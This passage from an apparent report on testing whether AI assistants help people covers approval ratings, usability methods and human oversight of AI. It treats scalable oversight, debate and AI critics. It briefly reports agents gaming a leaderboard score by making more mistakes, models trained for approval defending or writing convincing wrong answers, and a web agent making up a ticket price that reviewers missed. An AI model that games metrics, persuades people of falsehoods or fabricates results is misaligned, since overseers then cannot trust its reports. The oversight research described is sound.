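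This is not necessarily a loss, because approval can reflect more than a distorted measure of ability. Someone who wants a two-line answer may be better served by a weaker model that gives her one. The rating model above treats such differences between users as noise, and averaging discards them even when they reflect what helps each person. However, the 65% is a prediction about votes, and a user's taste for being told she is right would also raise it.

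A tool also helps only when people use it. Assistant A in the first example gives 0.5 units of help per task and B gives 0.2. If a user would use A for only three tasks in ten because she finds it tiresome, but would use B for eight, she would get 1.5 units of help from A or 1.6 from B. This argument holds only if the assistant does some good. If it does harm, its appeal increases the total harm because people use it more.

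Enjoyment also has value of its own. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work in human-AI task allocation*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) had 800 people act as managers and assign projects to either an AI system or a human worker. In the first experiment, participants were willing to give up one point of expected accuracy for about 3.5 points of the worker's enjoyment. In the second, which varied the stakes, they required 3.0 points of enjoyment per point of accuracy when the stakes were low and 6.1 when they were high. Participants weren't choosing for themselves, and the points were hypothetical, but few treated accuracy as all that mattered.

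The rating model can include this. Let a point of appeal be worth *w* points of help, so that the total value of an assistant is *h* + *wa*. With the standard deviations and correlation of the worked example, the covariance between value and rating is

Cov(*h* + *wa*, *h* + *a*) = −0.2 + 1.05*w*

This is positive when *w* is above about 0.19. If the managers' rate of 3.5 to 1 applied here, *w* would be 0.29, and choosing by rating would do slightly more good than harm. The case against choosing by rating can therefore depend on how much a pleasant experience is worth. But enjoyment is only part of appeal. A shopper who gives a high rating because she wrongly believes her new television has 8K resolution has gained nothing that should count as a benefit.

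Outcome measures also have faults, and companies can train assistants to exploit them, just as they can exploit votes. In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents that uses both votes and user behaviour, such as whether users download the files an agent makes. One of its scores measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the company changed this score in September because agents that made more mistakes had more chances to earn points, and an agent that got things right the first time earned none. In October Arena replaced another score, which had excluded sessions where nothing went wrong.

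An outcome measure can also impose someone else's idea of help, as a test of learning would on a user who only wants a parking permit. Her low rating may be the only sign that the company has misjudged what she wants. This is a strong reason to keep collecting approval ratings and to take complaints seriously, but a weaker reason to trust a high rating from someone who doesn't yet know the result. Liang and colleagues' shoppers had a clear goal, and they lowered their ratings when they learned that the assistant had failed them.

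## How to test whether an assistant helps

Liang and colleagues could tell a harmful shopping assistant from a useful one because they had decided what counted as a good purchase before anyone went shopping. Researchers in usability and in human factors, the study of how people operate equipment such as aircraft and medical devices, have long worked this way. Most of their tests also work for AI assistants, but the tests answer different questions, so the wrong one can give a precise result that doesn't answer the tester's question.

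### Tasks and success criteria set in advance

In a basic task test, the tester recruits people like the intended users, gives them realistic tasks, and measures effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. ISO/IEC (2006), a standard from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets out a Common Industry Format for reporting such tests. *Customized Common Industry Format Template for Electronic Health Record Usability Testing* (Schumacher and Lowry, 2010) adapts that format for health records. ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), which replaced the 2006 standard, covers every type of usability evaluation and has a place for criteria that the tester set beforehand.

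A tester who chooses the measure after seeing the results can pick the one on which her own assistant happened to do best. If two assistants are equally good and she compares them on ten unrelated measures, there is a 40% chance that at least one difference will look statistically significant.

A tester can find out whether an assistant helps by randomly assigning people to do a task with or without it. If people using an insurance assistant answer eight out of ten questions correctly, the assistant helped if people who read the policy themselves get six right, but not if they get nine. Where nearly everyone already uses an older assistant, comparing the new one with the old one may be more useful, but the result shows only whether the new one is better than the old one.

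*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) points out that some experiments on learning compare AI with strong alternatives, such as active classes or human tutors. An AI tutor that only matched a human tutor could still greatly help a student who would otherwise have no tutor.

Random assignment lets the tester attribute the difference to the assistant, but only for the tasks she chose. If the first page of the policy answers all her questions, she won't learn how people cope with the exclusions on page 30, even if she completes every part of the Common Industry Format.

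### Errors that could do serious harm

An average can hide a rare but dangerous mistake. An assistant may save patients time on most questions about their medicines and still lead one of them to take a dangerous combination of drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that makers of medical devices look for such mistakes directly. The FDA revised its 2016 guidance in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), but two consultancies, Research Collective and Emergo by UL, found in *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) that the core was unchanged.

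The manufacturer starts by listing the tasks users have to do. In a table from the FDA's 2026 slides, each task has a row listing the error a user might make, the harm that could follow and its severity. If an error could cause serious harm, the task is *critical*. For the medicines assistant, one critical task would be finding out whether a patient can take a new painkiller with her blood thinner.

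Under the FDA's 2016 text, the manufacturer then defines success for each critical task and watches representative users attempt them all in realistic conditions. The tester gives no help. She also doesn't ask users to think aloud, because explaining each step changes how people behave. She ignores how long a task takes unless speed matters medically, as it does with a defibrillator.

The observer records errors, including those the user doesn't notice, and close calls, in which the user makes a mistake but recovers in time. Interviews come afterwards and can't replace observation, because someone may make several errors and have no complaints. *Challenges and Paradoxes of Human Factors in Health Technology Design* (Morita and Cafazzo, 2016) describes nurses in Toronto who preferred a new device with attractive colours and an engaging scroll wheel, but made numerous errors with it and failed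 to complete tasks. The paper gives no figures. It also mentions radiotherapy staff who would normally say they had done every safety check, although observers had seen them often skip checks.

The FDA generally recommends testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. In a study the guidance cites, groups of 15 found an average of 97% of the known problems in one piece of software. A group this size is good for discovering problems, but it doesn't show that an error is rare. If none of the 15 people makes a particular error, the true rate could still be as high as 18%, with 95% confidence. The FDA therefore has manufacturers trace the cause of each error they observe instead of relying on the count.

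### Mistakes planted in the AI's output

A good assistant makes few mistakes, so a short test may not contain any. The tester can plant some and score people separately on cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on each. A simulated AI gave advice, which was wrong for six plates. The mistakes came at the same points in the sequence for everyone, so all participants had seen the same mix of good and bad advice before each mistake. The food shown at those points varied at random, which kept one difficult plate from distorting the result.

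In the main group, 65 people saw two kinds of explanation, one for each half of the plates. One showed photos of four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

| Result | Photos of similar meals | Lists of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Correct overall, from the two rows above | 74% | 73% |
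| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

The two kinds of explanation look equally good on overall accuracy. A tester who measured only that would have missed the 15-point difference when the AI was wrong, and a tester who went by users' preferences would have chosen the lists.

Separate scores can also show what people add to the AI. Participants who worked without it were right only 46% of the time, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question, while those with explained advice were right 74% of the time. The assistant clearly helped them, but its advice was right 75% of the time, so they would have done just as well by accepting all of it. They rejected more than half of the bad advice, but also enough good advice to cancel out the gain.

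Planted mistakes have to resemble the ones the assistant really makes, because absurd mistakes are too easy to catch. They also tend to be too frequent. Someone who sees six mistakes in 24 answers may become warier than someone whose assistant makes one mistake in 500, and the test would then overstate the share of mistakes people catch in ordinary use. The tester must also correct the mistakes afterwards, so that no participant leaves with a false belief about their medicines.

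### Guessing what the AI will say

Researchers who study AI explanations have often used a simpler test, in which people see an explanation and predict the AI's answer. This *proxy task* stands in for the decision people would really have to make. In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues gave 183 people the true fat content of each plate and asked them, "What will the AI decide?"

In the proxy task, people predicted the AI's answer equally well with both kinds of explanation, at 64%. Most of them (62%) preferred the photos, whereas most people who made the real decision preferred the lists. The proxy task therefore reversed which explanation people preferred, and it did not show the difference in how well they coped with the AI's mistakes. The two experiments used different people, but the researchers repeated both and got the same main results.

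The reversal may be due to differences in attention. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when judging a plate of food, they can glance at it and accept the advice. Eleven people who made the real decision while thinking aloud also mostly preferred the photos, perhaps because talking made them study the explanations more closely.

Participants in the proxy task preferred the explanations that helped people more when the AI was wrong. That looks like luck, since accuracy on the same task did not differ between the explanations. Predicting the AI is a sensible test when users actually need to do this, for example to decide which questions to hand over to it.

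### Pausing the task to ask what is happening

A user can do everything right and still have little idea of what is going on, especially when an AI agent does most of the work. In the late 1980s the engineer Mica Endsley developed a test of how well pilots in flight simulators understand their situation, called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The tester stops the simulation at moments the pilot can't predict, blanks the displays and asks questions. The questions cover facts, such as the position of the nearest aircraft, as well as what those facts mean and what will happen in the next minute. The tester then compares the answers with the simulator's record.

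With an agent that books trips, the tester could pause the session, hide the screen and ask the user what the agent has booked so far, how much of the budget is left and what it will do next. The share of correct answers shows how much she knew at that moment. It doesn't show whether she would have stepped in if the agent had made a mistake, so the tester needs to plant mistakes as well.

The pauses can distort the result. Once a user has been through one, she may start memorising prices in case the tester asks again. The test also penalises people for not remembering things they could look up in a second, which is a bigger problem on a website than in a cockpit. A good question is therefore about something the user needs to have in mind to notice a problem.

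The FDA recommends using direct questions to test knowledge that an observer can't see in people's behaviour, such as whether a nurse knows never to use a device in oxygen-rich air. It advises keeping the questions open and neutral. "What does the policy exclude?" is better than "Did you notice that the policy excludes floods?", which gives away the answer.

### Confidence compared with accuracy

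A general rating at the end of a session can't show which tasks misled the user. In *Metacognition and system usability*, Ackerman, Parush and colleagues (2016) proposed a Metacognitive Usability Profile. After each task, users state how confident they are that they succeeded, and the tester compares their answers with the results. When 100 people used two versions of a project management system, their overall usability ratings didn't differ between versions, but the task-by-task analysis revealed many differences and showed that overconfidence was associated with poor performance.

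It is useful to measure both the calibration and the resolution of a user's confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) defines *calibration* as how well the level of confidence matches the level of accuracy. A user who averages 85% confidence on ten insurance questions and gets seven right is overconfident by 15 points. *Resolution* is how well a user's confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. A user who gives 70% for every question and gets seven right is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't indicate which three answers to check.

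Researchers often express resolution as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about which answers are right. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), the average was 0.75 for people without AI and 0.70 for people with a plain assistant, a difference that could be chance. The measure can't be calculated for someone who got everything right or everything wrong, which excluded 303 of the 704 participants. A tester who uses it therefore needs more or harder questions.

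Guessing can also distort measures of self-knowledge, a problem Vuorre (2021) considers underappreciated. Suppose one person knows the answers to 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions and another knows 20%. Both guess the rest and report honestly when they are guessing. Both have perfect self-knowledge, but because half of their guesses are right, the first scores about 0.88 on resolution and the second 0.67. An assistant that only improved people's accuracy could therefore seem to have improved their self-knowledge too.

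The effect of AI on self-assessment varies between experiments. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes work by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI raised people's scores by about three points, but people overestimated their scores by about four, a larger overestimate than without AI. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that AI advice had no clear effect on the link between confidence and accuracy. Participants in *Designing Against Deskilling* underestimated their scores with or without AI. A tester therefore can't assume that users of a new assistant will be overconfident.

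### Taking the assistant away

If people need to learn something from their work, a test also has to measure how well they do without the assistant. In a withdrawal test, one group practises with the assistant and another without it, and then everyone does a similar task alone. A delayed test adds a gap, usually of days, to measure what people retain. Kewenig and colleagues used both when they removed their planning panels for the second brief and tested recall three days later.

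*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a withdrawal test with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some could also use a plain chat with GPT-4, and some could also use a tutor version that had the correct solutions and gave hints instead of answers.

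| Average score, out of 100 | Practice, with any help | Exam, alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chat, compared with no AI | +13.7 | −5.4 |
| Tutor version, compared with no AI | +36.1 | −0.4 |

The plain chat improved practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, a modest loss of 5.4 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The tutor version improved practice scores by 127%, with no clear effect on the exam. According to the working-paper version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students misjudged both tools. Those with the plain chat didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor believed they had done better on the exam.

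This result shows that students learned less from practising with the plain chat than they would have without it. It doesn't show that students lost mathematics they already knew, because showing that would require a test from before the AI was introduced. The exam was in the same session as the practice, so it couldn't measure what students remembered a month later.

Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI helped students learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher than the others on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 5.1 points higher a week later. Their essays were hardly better than the other students' while they had AI, but the ones they wrote without it a week later were clearer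 and more relevant. They also estimated their own gains fairly accurately.

How students used the AI may explain much of the difference. In Turkey, the most common message to the plain chat was "What is the answer?", while the undergraduates most often asked for explanations. The ages, subjects and AI models also differed. The results of a withdrawal test therefore apply only to the tool tested and the way students used it, so a school that wants to know whether a current assistant helps has to run its own test.

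### How many people a test needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether assistant B helps people more than assistant A, and would care about a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. It wants 80% *power*, which means that if the difference really is that large, the test will detect it four times out of five. With a different group for each assistant, the number of people per group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

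where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *d* = 0.3, the company needs about 175 people per group, or 350 in all. Halving the difference it wants to detect would quadruple that number.

A within-subjects experiment, in which each person uses both assistants, needs fewer people. The more closely a person's two scores correlate, the fewer it needs:

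*n* = 2 × (1 − *r*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

With a correlation *r* of 0.6, about 70 people are enough, a fifth of the 350, although each has to do twice as much.

The saving depends on people starting the second round as if the first hadn't happened. Having half of them start with A and half with B cancels out practice and tiredness only if these are the same in both orders. They aren't if one assistant leaves more behind than the other, which testers call *carry-over*. Each assistant's carry-over adds to the score people later get with the other one, so on average

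measured lead of B = true lead of B − (carry-over from B − carry-over from A) / 2

Suppose B teaches people to find the right clause in an insurance policy, and they keep 0.2 standard deviations of that benefit when they switch to A. If using A has no lasting effect, B's true lead of 0.3 shrinks to 0.2 in the results. The power of a test with 70 people then falls from 80% to about 46%, so the company would probably conclude that it had found no difference. With a larger carry-over, B could appear worse than A.

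A break between rounds lets people recover from tiredness, but it won't make them forget how to read a policy if they learned that in the first round. The tester can avoid this carry-over by comparing only first-round results, but with 70 people that leaves 35 per group, enough to detect only differences of about 0.67 standard deviations or more. Separate groups are safer for an assistant that may teach people something. If everyone takes an ability test beforehand and its scores correlate at 0.6 with the final scores, adjusting for them cuts the number of people needed from 175 per group to about 112.

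### People who are missing from the results

Random assignment keeps a comparison fair only if people stay in the groups they were assigned to. METR's second experiment lost some of the developers keenest on AI, and some of the tasks best suited to it, because developers didn't want to work without AI.

Suppose a tester assigns 100 people to each group. In the group with the assistant, 95 finish and 62 of them succeed. In the group without it, 70 finish and 42 succeed. Among those who finished, the success rate is 65% with the assistant and 60% without it. If all 30 people who left the second group would have succeeded, and the five who left the first would have failed, the rates would be 62% with the assistant and 72% without it. Under the opposite assumptions, they would be 67% and 42%. Reporting the range between these two extremes is more honest than reporting the five-point lead alone.

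Losing fewer participants is better still. People accept a short period without AI more easily than a month, and nobody has to give up AI if the comparison is with an older assistant. Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes to groups within normal lessons, and found no difference in absence between the groups.

The tester should also keep people in their assigned group when she analyses the results, even if they ignored the instructions. Only about 68% of the undergraduates who were allowed AI used it, but Contractor and Reyes compared everyone who was allowed it with everyone who wasn't. The 0.27 standard deviation effect they found is therefore the effect of having access. If access made no difference to students who didn't use AI, the effect on those who did was about 0.4 standard deviations. Comparing users with non-users could have mixed the effect of AI with whatever made some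 students keener to try it.

### Errors by AI judges

Testers increasingly use an AI model to score outcomes such as essays and reports. If the model scores everyone too high by the same amount, the error cancels out when testers compare the groups. Random scoring errors, however, make a real difference between groups harder to detect. If only 64% of the variation in the model's scores reflects real quality, a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations shrinks to 0.24, and testers need about 273 people per group instead of 175.

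The most serious problem is a judge that favours something one assistant produces more of, such as headings. The tester can remove the formatting, as Kewenig and colleagues did, hide which assistant each person used, and choose a judge from a different model family than either assistant. None of these steps guarantees that the bias has gone, so human experts should also score a random sample without knowing which group each piece came from. The tester can then correct the judge's result:

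corrected difference = judge's difference on all the work + (experts' difference − judge's difference, both on the sample)

If the judge rates B 0.20 points higher both overall and on the sample, but the experts rate B only 0.05 points higher on the sample, the corrected difference is 0.05. The correction is only as precise as the sample allows, and the experts need the same precautions as the judge. Bastani and colleagues hired independent graders, who used a scoring guide written by teachers, because the students' own teachers might have let their expectations influence the grades.

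### Approval reported beside outcomes

Testers should still ask users what they think, but keep the answers separate from the results. The table shows a hypothetical test with 100 people per assistant.

| Number of users | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and succeeded | 50 | 55 |
| Satisfied but failed | 30 | 5 |
| Dissatisfied but succeeded | 10 | 25 |
| Dissatisfied and failed | 10 | 15 |

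With assistant A, 80% of users are satisfied and 60% succeed at their task. With assistant B, 60% are satisfied and 80% succeed. Averaging the two figures gives both assistants a score of 70, even though six times as many users are satisfied with A despite failing their task. The 25 users who succeeded with B but were dissatisfied are worth interviewing, because the company may be able to fix what annoyed them without making B less helpful.

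A company that has to choose one assistant can set a minimum for the outcome before the test, then choose the version users approve of most among those that meet it. It might accept a more pleasant assistant if users' success rate is at most three percentage points lower than with the current one. The whole confidence interval for the difference has to lie within that limit. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, since a test with a dozen people will rarely show one between any two assistants.

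## Which of these tests work for human oversight of AI

An insurer might have an AI agent draft decisions on claims and an employee approve each one before it goes out. The employee oversees the agent, but she is also a user of the tool she checks it with, such as a screen that lists the agent's steps or a second AI system that points out possible mistakes. She can like this tool and feel sure of her decisions while missing more errors than she would without it.

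*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that evaluations of systems with human checkpoints seldom test whether users trust AI output they haven't checked. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures.

### Errors caught, correct work passed and time taken

A review tool should help the employee stop wrong decisions and approve right ones without taking too long. Overall accuracy can't replace measuring each of these separately, because most of the agent's decisions may be right. If 20 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, an employee who approves everything unread is 98% accurate but stops none of the wrong decisions.

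Suppose she catches 8 of the 20 errors with tool A and wrongly stops 10 correct decisions. With tool B, she catches 16 errors but wrongly stops 60 correct decisions. Her accuracy is lower with B (93.6%, against 97.8% with A), even though she catches twice as many errors. If each wrongly stopped decision takes ten minutes to sort out, B adds about an hour of work for each extra error caught. That hour is well worth spending if the error would leave someone unable to pay for an operation, but not if it would only delay a small refund.

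### Non-experts scored against expert answers

Some AI safety researchers already run experiments that resemble usability tests. They study how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them at a task, a problem called *scalable oversight*. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes a design called *sandwiching*, in which the model is better at a task than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts use the model to do the task without expert help, and experts then judge how well they did.

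Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version that used published answers in place of the experts. Non-experts answered multiple-choice exam questions and questions about 5,000-word stories. They had five minutes for each story question. They answered 100 questions with a chat assistant and another 100 without it.

| Average | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, non-experts alone | 57% | 49% |
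| Accuracy, model alone with its best method | 66% | 67% |
| Accuracy, non-experts with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Accuracy, experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |
| Confidence, non-experts alone | 54% | 38% |
| Confidence, non-experts with the model | 80% | 75% |

People with the model did better than either people or the model alone. Their confidence rose even more than their accuracy. This helped on the story questions, where they had been underconfident and their confidence now roughly matched their results. On the exam questions, they became overconfident by about five points. When the participants' combined vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

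The results come from four people per task, because the researchers excluded the best performer in each group for knowing too much to count as a non-expert. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers don't. The model is very old, and non-experts would have little to add to a current model's answers to these questions, but the design is still useful with harder ones.

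### One adviser or two debaters

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in *consultancy*. In consultancy experiments, a single AI adviser argues for an answer and the judge can question it. Researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. In *debate*, two AI models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one.

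*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had people answer questions about stories that only the AI models could read. The models could quote the story, and a tool confirmed which quotations were genuine. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and recruited some judges with mainstream views and others with sceptical views. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known developments in science and technology, and chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

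| Human judges' accuracy | Without or before help | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, stories | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, adviser group | 61% | 60% | – |
| The same experiment, debate group | 63% | – | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, adviser group | 51% | 49% | – |
| Carro and colleagues, debate group | 41% | – | 58% |

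Judges did better after debate in all three experiments, but the newest result is less decisive than it looks. The debate group's 16-point gain was statistically significant, but the group had more room to improve because it started ten points below the adviser group and below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply about 90 judges in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group. With groups that small, the nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance.

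The comparison also favours debate by design, because an adviser who is wrong half the time is far less reliable than an assistant anyone would choose to use. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this weakness in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used weaker AI models as judges on nine tasks, and debate beat the single adviser on all of them. But debate clearly beat giving the judge no help only when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic.

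All three experiments with people recorded judges' confidence. Khan and colleagues found that confidence matched accuracy better after debate than after consultancy. In the COVID-19 experiment, a single adviser tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right. Carro and colleagues found that confidence could help separate right judgements from wrong ones. Across their debate and group-discussion experiments, 61% of judgements after the debate were right, compared with 75% of those made with at least 85% confidence. Those judges were still overconfident, though, and only 28% of judgements were made with that much confidence.

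Khan and colleagues also tested selecting arguments for the judge's approval, by generating several at a time and keeping the one an AI model predicted would be most persuasive. With AI judges, this made debates more accurate but consultancy less accurate, because the adviser became especially good at defending wrong answers. In these experiments, selecting for approval therefore helped only when an opponent could expose bad arguments. The models that learned to write convincing wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiments had no such opponent.

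AI judges are a poor substitute for people in these tests. In Carro and colleagues' work, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. A developer who tested a review method on one AI judge could easily reach the wrong conclusion about whether it helps human reviewers.

### AI critics and planted bugs

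In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained an AI critic, CriticGPT, to read computer code and list its faults. They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Each contractor described the bug so that others could tell whether a review had found it. The contractors also tried to make sure an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

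CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than experienced programmers, who took a median of about 50 minutes per review. It also made more pointless complaints and reported more nonexistent bugs. People who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

The researchers recorded which reviews contractors preferred as well as the bugs the reviews caught. Contractors preferred AI reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, and they preferred CriticGPT's reviews 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors. But in a separate test of whether critics helped people make the right decision, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. The critic's comments made no significant difference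 to how often they chose correctly.

That test used an earlier critic and harder problems, so it doesn't contradict the main result. But it shows why a company should score the reviewer's final decision and not just the critic's comments. A critic can list many real faults and still miss the one that makes the program fail.

### What to show a fact-checker

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) showed different groups of people different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and the researchers had reliable labels for every sentence. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least sure. It judged 60% of these correctly, while people working without its help judged 69% correctly.

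Only one of the nine kinds of help tested significantly improved overall accuracy. People who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73% of the time. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, their accuracy rose from 71% to 79%. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help.

Also showing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right. When it was wrong, people did significantly worse than they would have alone, which cancelled out the gain. A version that presented a full case for each side, much like a one-round debate, neither helped nor misled people. Debate therefore isn't always the best aid, and people who can read the sources themselves may not need it.

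Human reviewers can raise accuracy even when the AI is better overall. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the AI fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time. When people decided the 280 uncertain cases by majority vote, accuracy rose to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when they had the quotations.

When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with raters who had more practice, people working alone had become much more accurate and the quotations no longer helped. The version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores now made raters less accurate. A company that tests a review tool on new employees should test it again once they have experience.

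### Reviewing an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, in effect usability tests, of Magentic-UI, an AI agent that does tasks on websites. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, people asked the agent whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent made up a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three people noticed.

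The second study compared three ways to summarise the agent's work. Participants decided whether finished answers were correct, then ranked the three summaries and the original display by preference.

| Summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 2.75 |
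| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 2.17 |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 2.08 |

People did best with the checklist and also liked it most, so preference matched performance here. The match is weak evidence, because each summary came with different questions and the checklist barely beat the linked text in the rankings. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow but can hide a mistake within a step.

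In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display and compared it with the original. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, average time fell from 233 to 221 seconds, and confidence rose from 4.2 to 4.6 out of 7. However, the other published averages imply that people caught no more wrong answers with the new display (13 of 24 with each). The whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people rejected with the original display but not with the new one.

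Confidence rose most when people accepted a wrong answer, averaging 3.6 with the original display and 4.8 with the new one. The study was too small to rule out a difference of even 20 percentage points in errors caught. Still, a company that looked only at speed and confidence would have concluded that the new display made its reviewers better at catching mistakes, when there was no evidence that it did.

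### Which designs carry over

The table applies the tests from usability research to someone who reviews AI work.

| Test | What it needs | Whether oversight supplies it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing reviewers with and without a tool | Cases with known answers | Often, up to the level of human experts | Carries over |
| Scoring non-experts against experts | People who know more than the reviewers | Only where experts can judge the work | Carries over as a rehearsal for harder work |
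| Planted errors | Mistakes that the tester knows about and can remove afterwards | Yes, for most routine work | Carries over if they resemble real mistakes |
| Delayed outcomes | Consequences that appear in time and that the tester can trace to a decision | Sometimes | Carries over for approved work, but not for rejected work |
| Confidence compared with accuracy | Known answers | Wherever the tests above work | Carries over as an addition to them |
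| Pausing to ask what the agent has done | A record of the agent's actions | Usually | Shows what reviewers know, but not which errors they catch |
| Taking the tool away | A period of review without it | Usually | Shows whether reviewers could manage without it |
| Satisfaction with the review tool | Reviewers' opinions | Always | Doesn't replace any of the others |

Delayed outcomes suit the insurer well, because customers appeal against decisions and auditors find overpayments. But these outcomes mostly reveal errors in decisions that the employee approved. If she wrongly stops a correct decision, it never goes out, so nobody appeals. An insurer that counted only appeals would favour a tool that made her stop almost everything. The insurer can correct for this by having a second person check a random sample of the decisions she stopped.

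Satisfaction still matters, because reviewers who hate a tool will find ways around it. Most of the evidence that reviewers choose tools with which they catch fewer errors is indirect. The clearest case is Buçinca and colleagues' nutrition experiment, in which most people preferred the explanations that left them worse at rejecting bad advice. In the agent study, however, the preferred summary was also the most effective. An employer therefore can't assume that a popular review tool is either good or bad.

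### Work beyond human experts

All the tests that score reviewers directly need a way to establish which work is wrong. If an AI system produces a plan that no expert can assess, a tester can't tell whether the reviewer was right to approve it. The tester could plant an obvious error in the plan, but that would only test whether the reviewer catches obvious errors.

The best approach is to test the AI tool on problems with known answers. A tester can give the same tool to specialists, graduates and students, and see whether it still helps as the gap between the reviewer and the AI widens. If it stops helping students on problems that specialists can solve, it probably won't help specialists on problems that nobody can solve. If it keeps helping students, the result is harder to interpret, because the kind of gap matters as well as its size. Kenton and colleagues found that debate clearly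 helped judges who lacked access to a text, but they found no clear benefit for judges who lacked skill, as future overseers often will.

Some work can also be checked directly. A tester can run a program, have a computer check a mathematical proof, or wait to see whether a forecast comes true. She can then score the reviewer even if no human could have produced the work. This helps less with a long-term strategy or a safety argument, where an error may become clear only after it has caused harm.

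### Rare errors

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the *low-prevalence effect*.

The effect could badly distort a test of oversight. Suppose the insurer's agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and the insurer tests its employee on a sample in which half the decisions are wrong. If the rates from the image search applied, the insurer would expect her to miss 7 of the 100 errors, but she would miss 30 in ordinary work. Insurance decisions aren't images, so the real numbers would differ, but the test would probably still underestimate how many errors she misses.

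Carelessness isn't the only possible reason. Suppose each decision gives the employee a feeling of suspicion that varies along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for correct decisions and on *d* for wrong ones. She stops any decision whose suspicion exceeds a threshold *t*. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, and missing an error costs *k* times as much as stopping a correct decision, the threshold with the lowest total cost is

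*t* = *d*/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)/(*pk*)]/*d*

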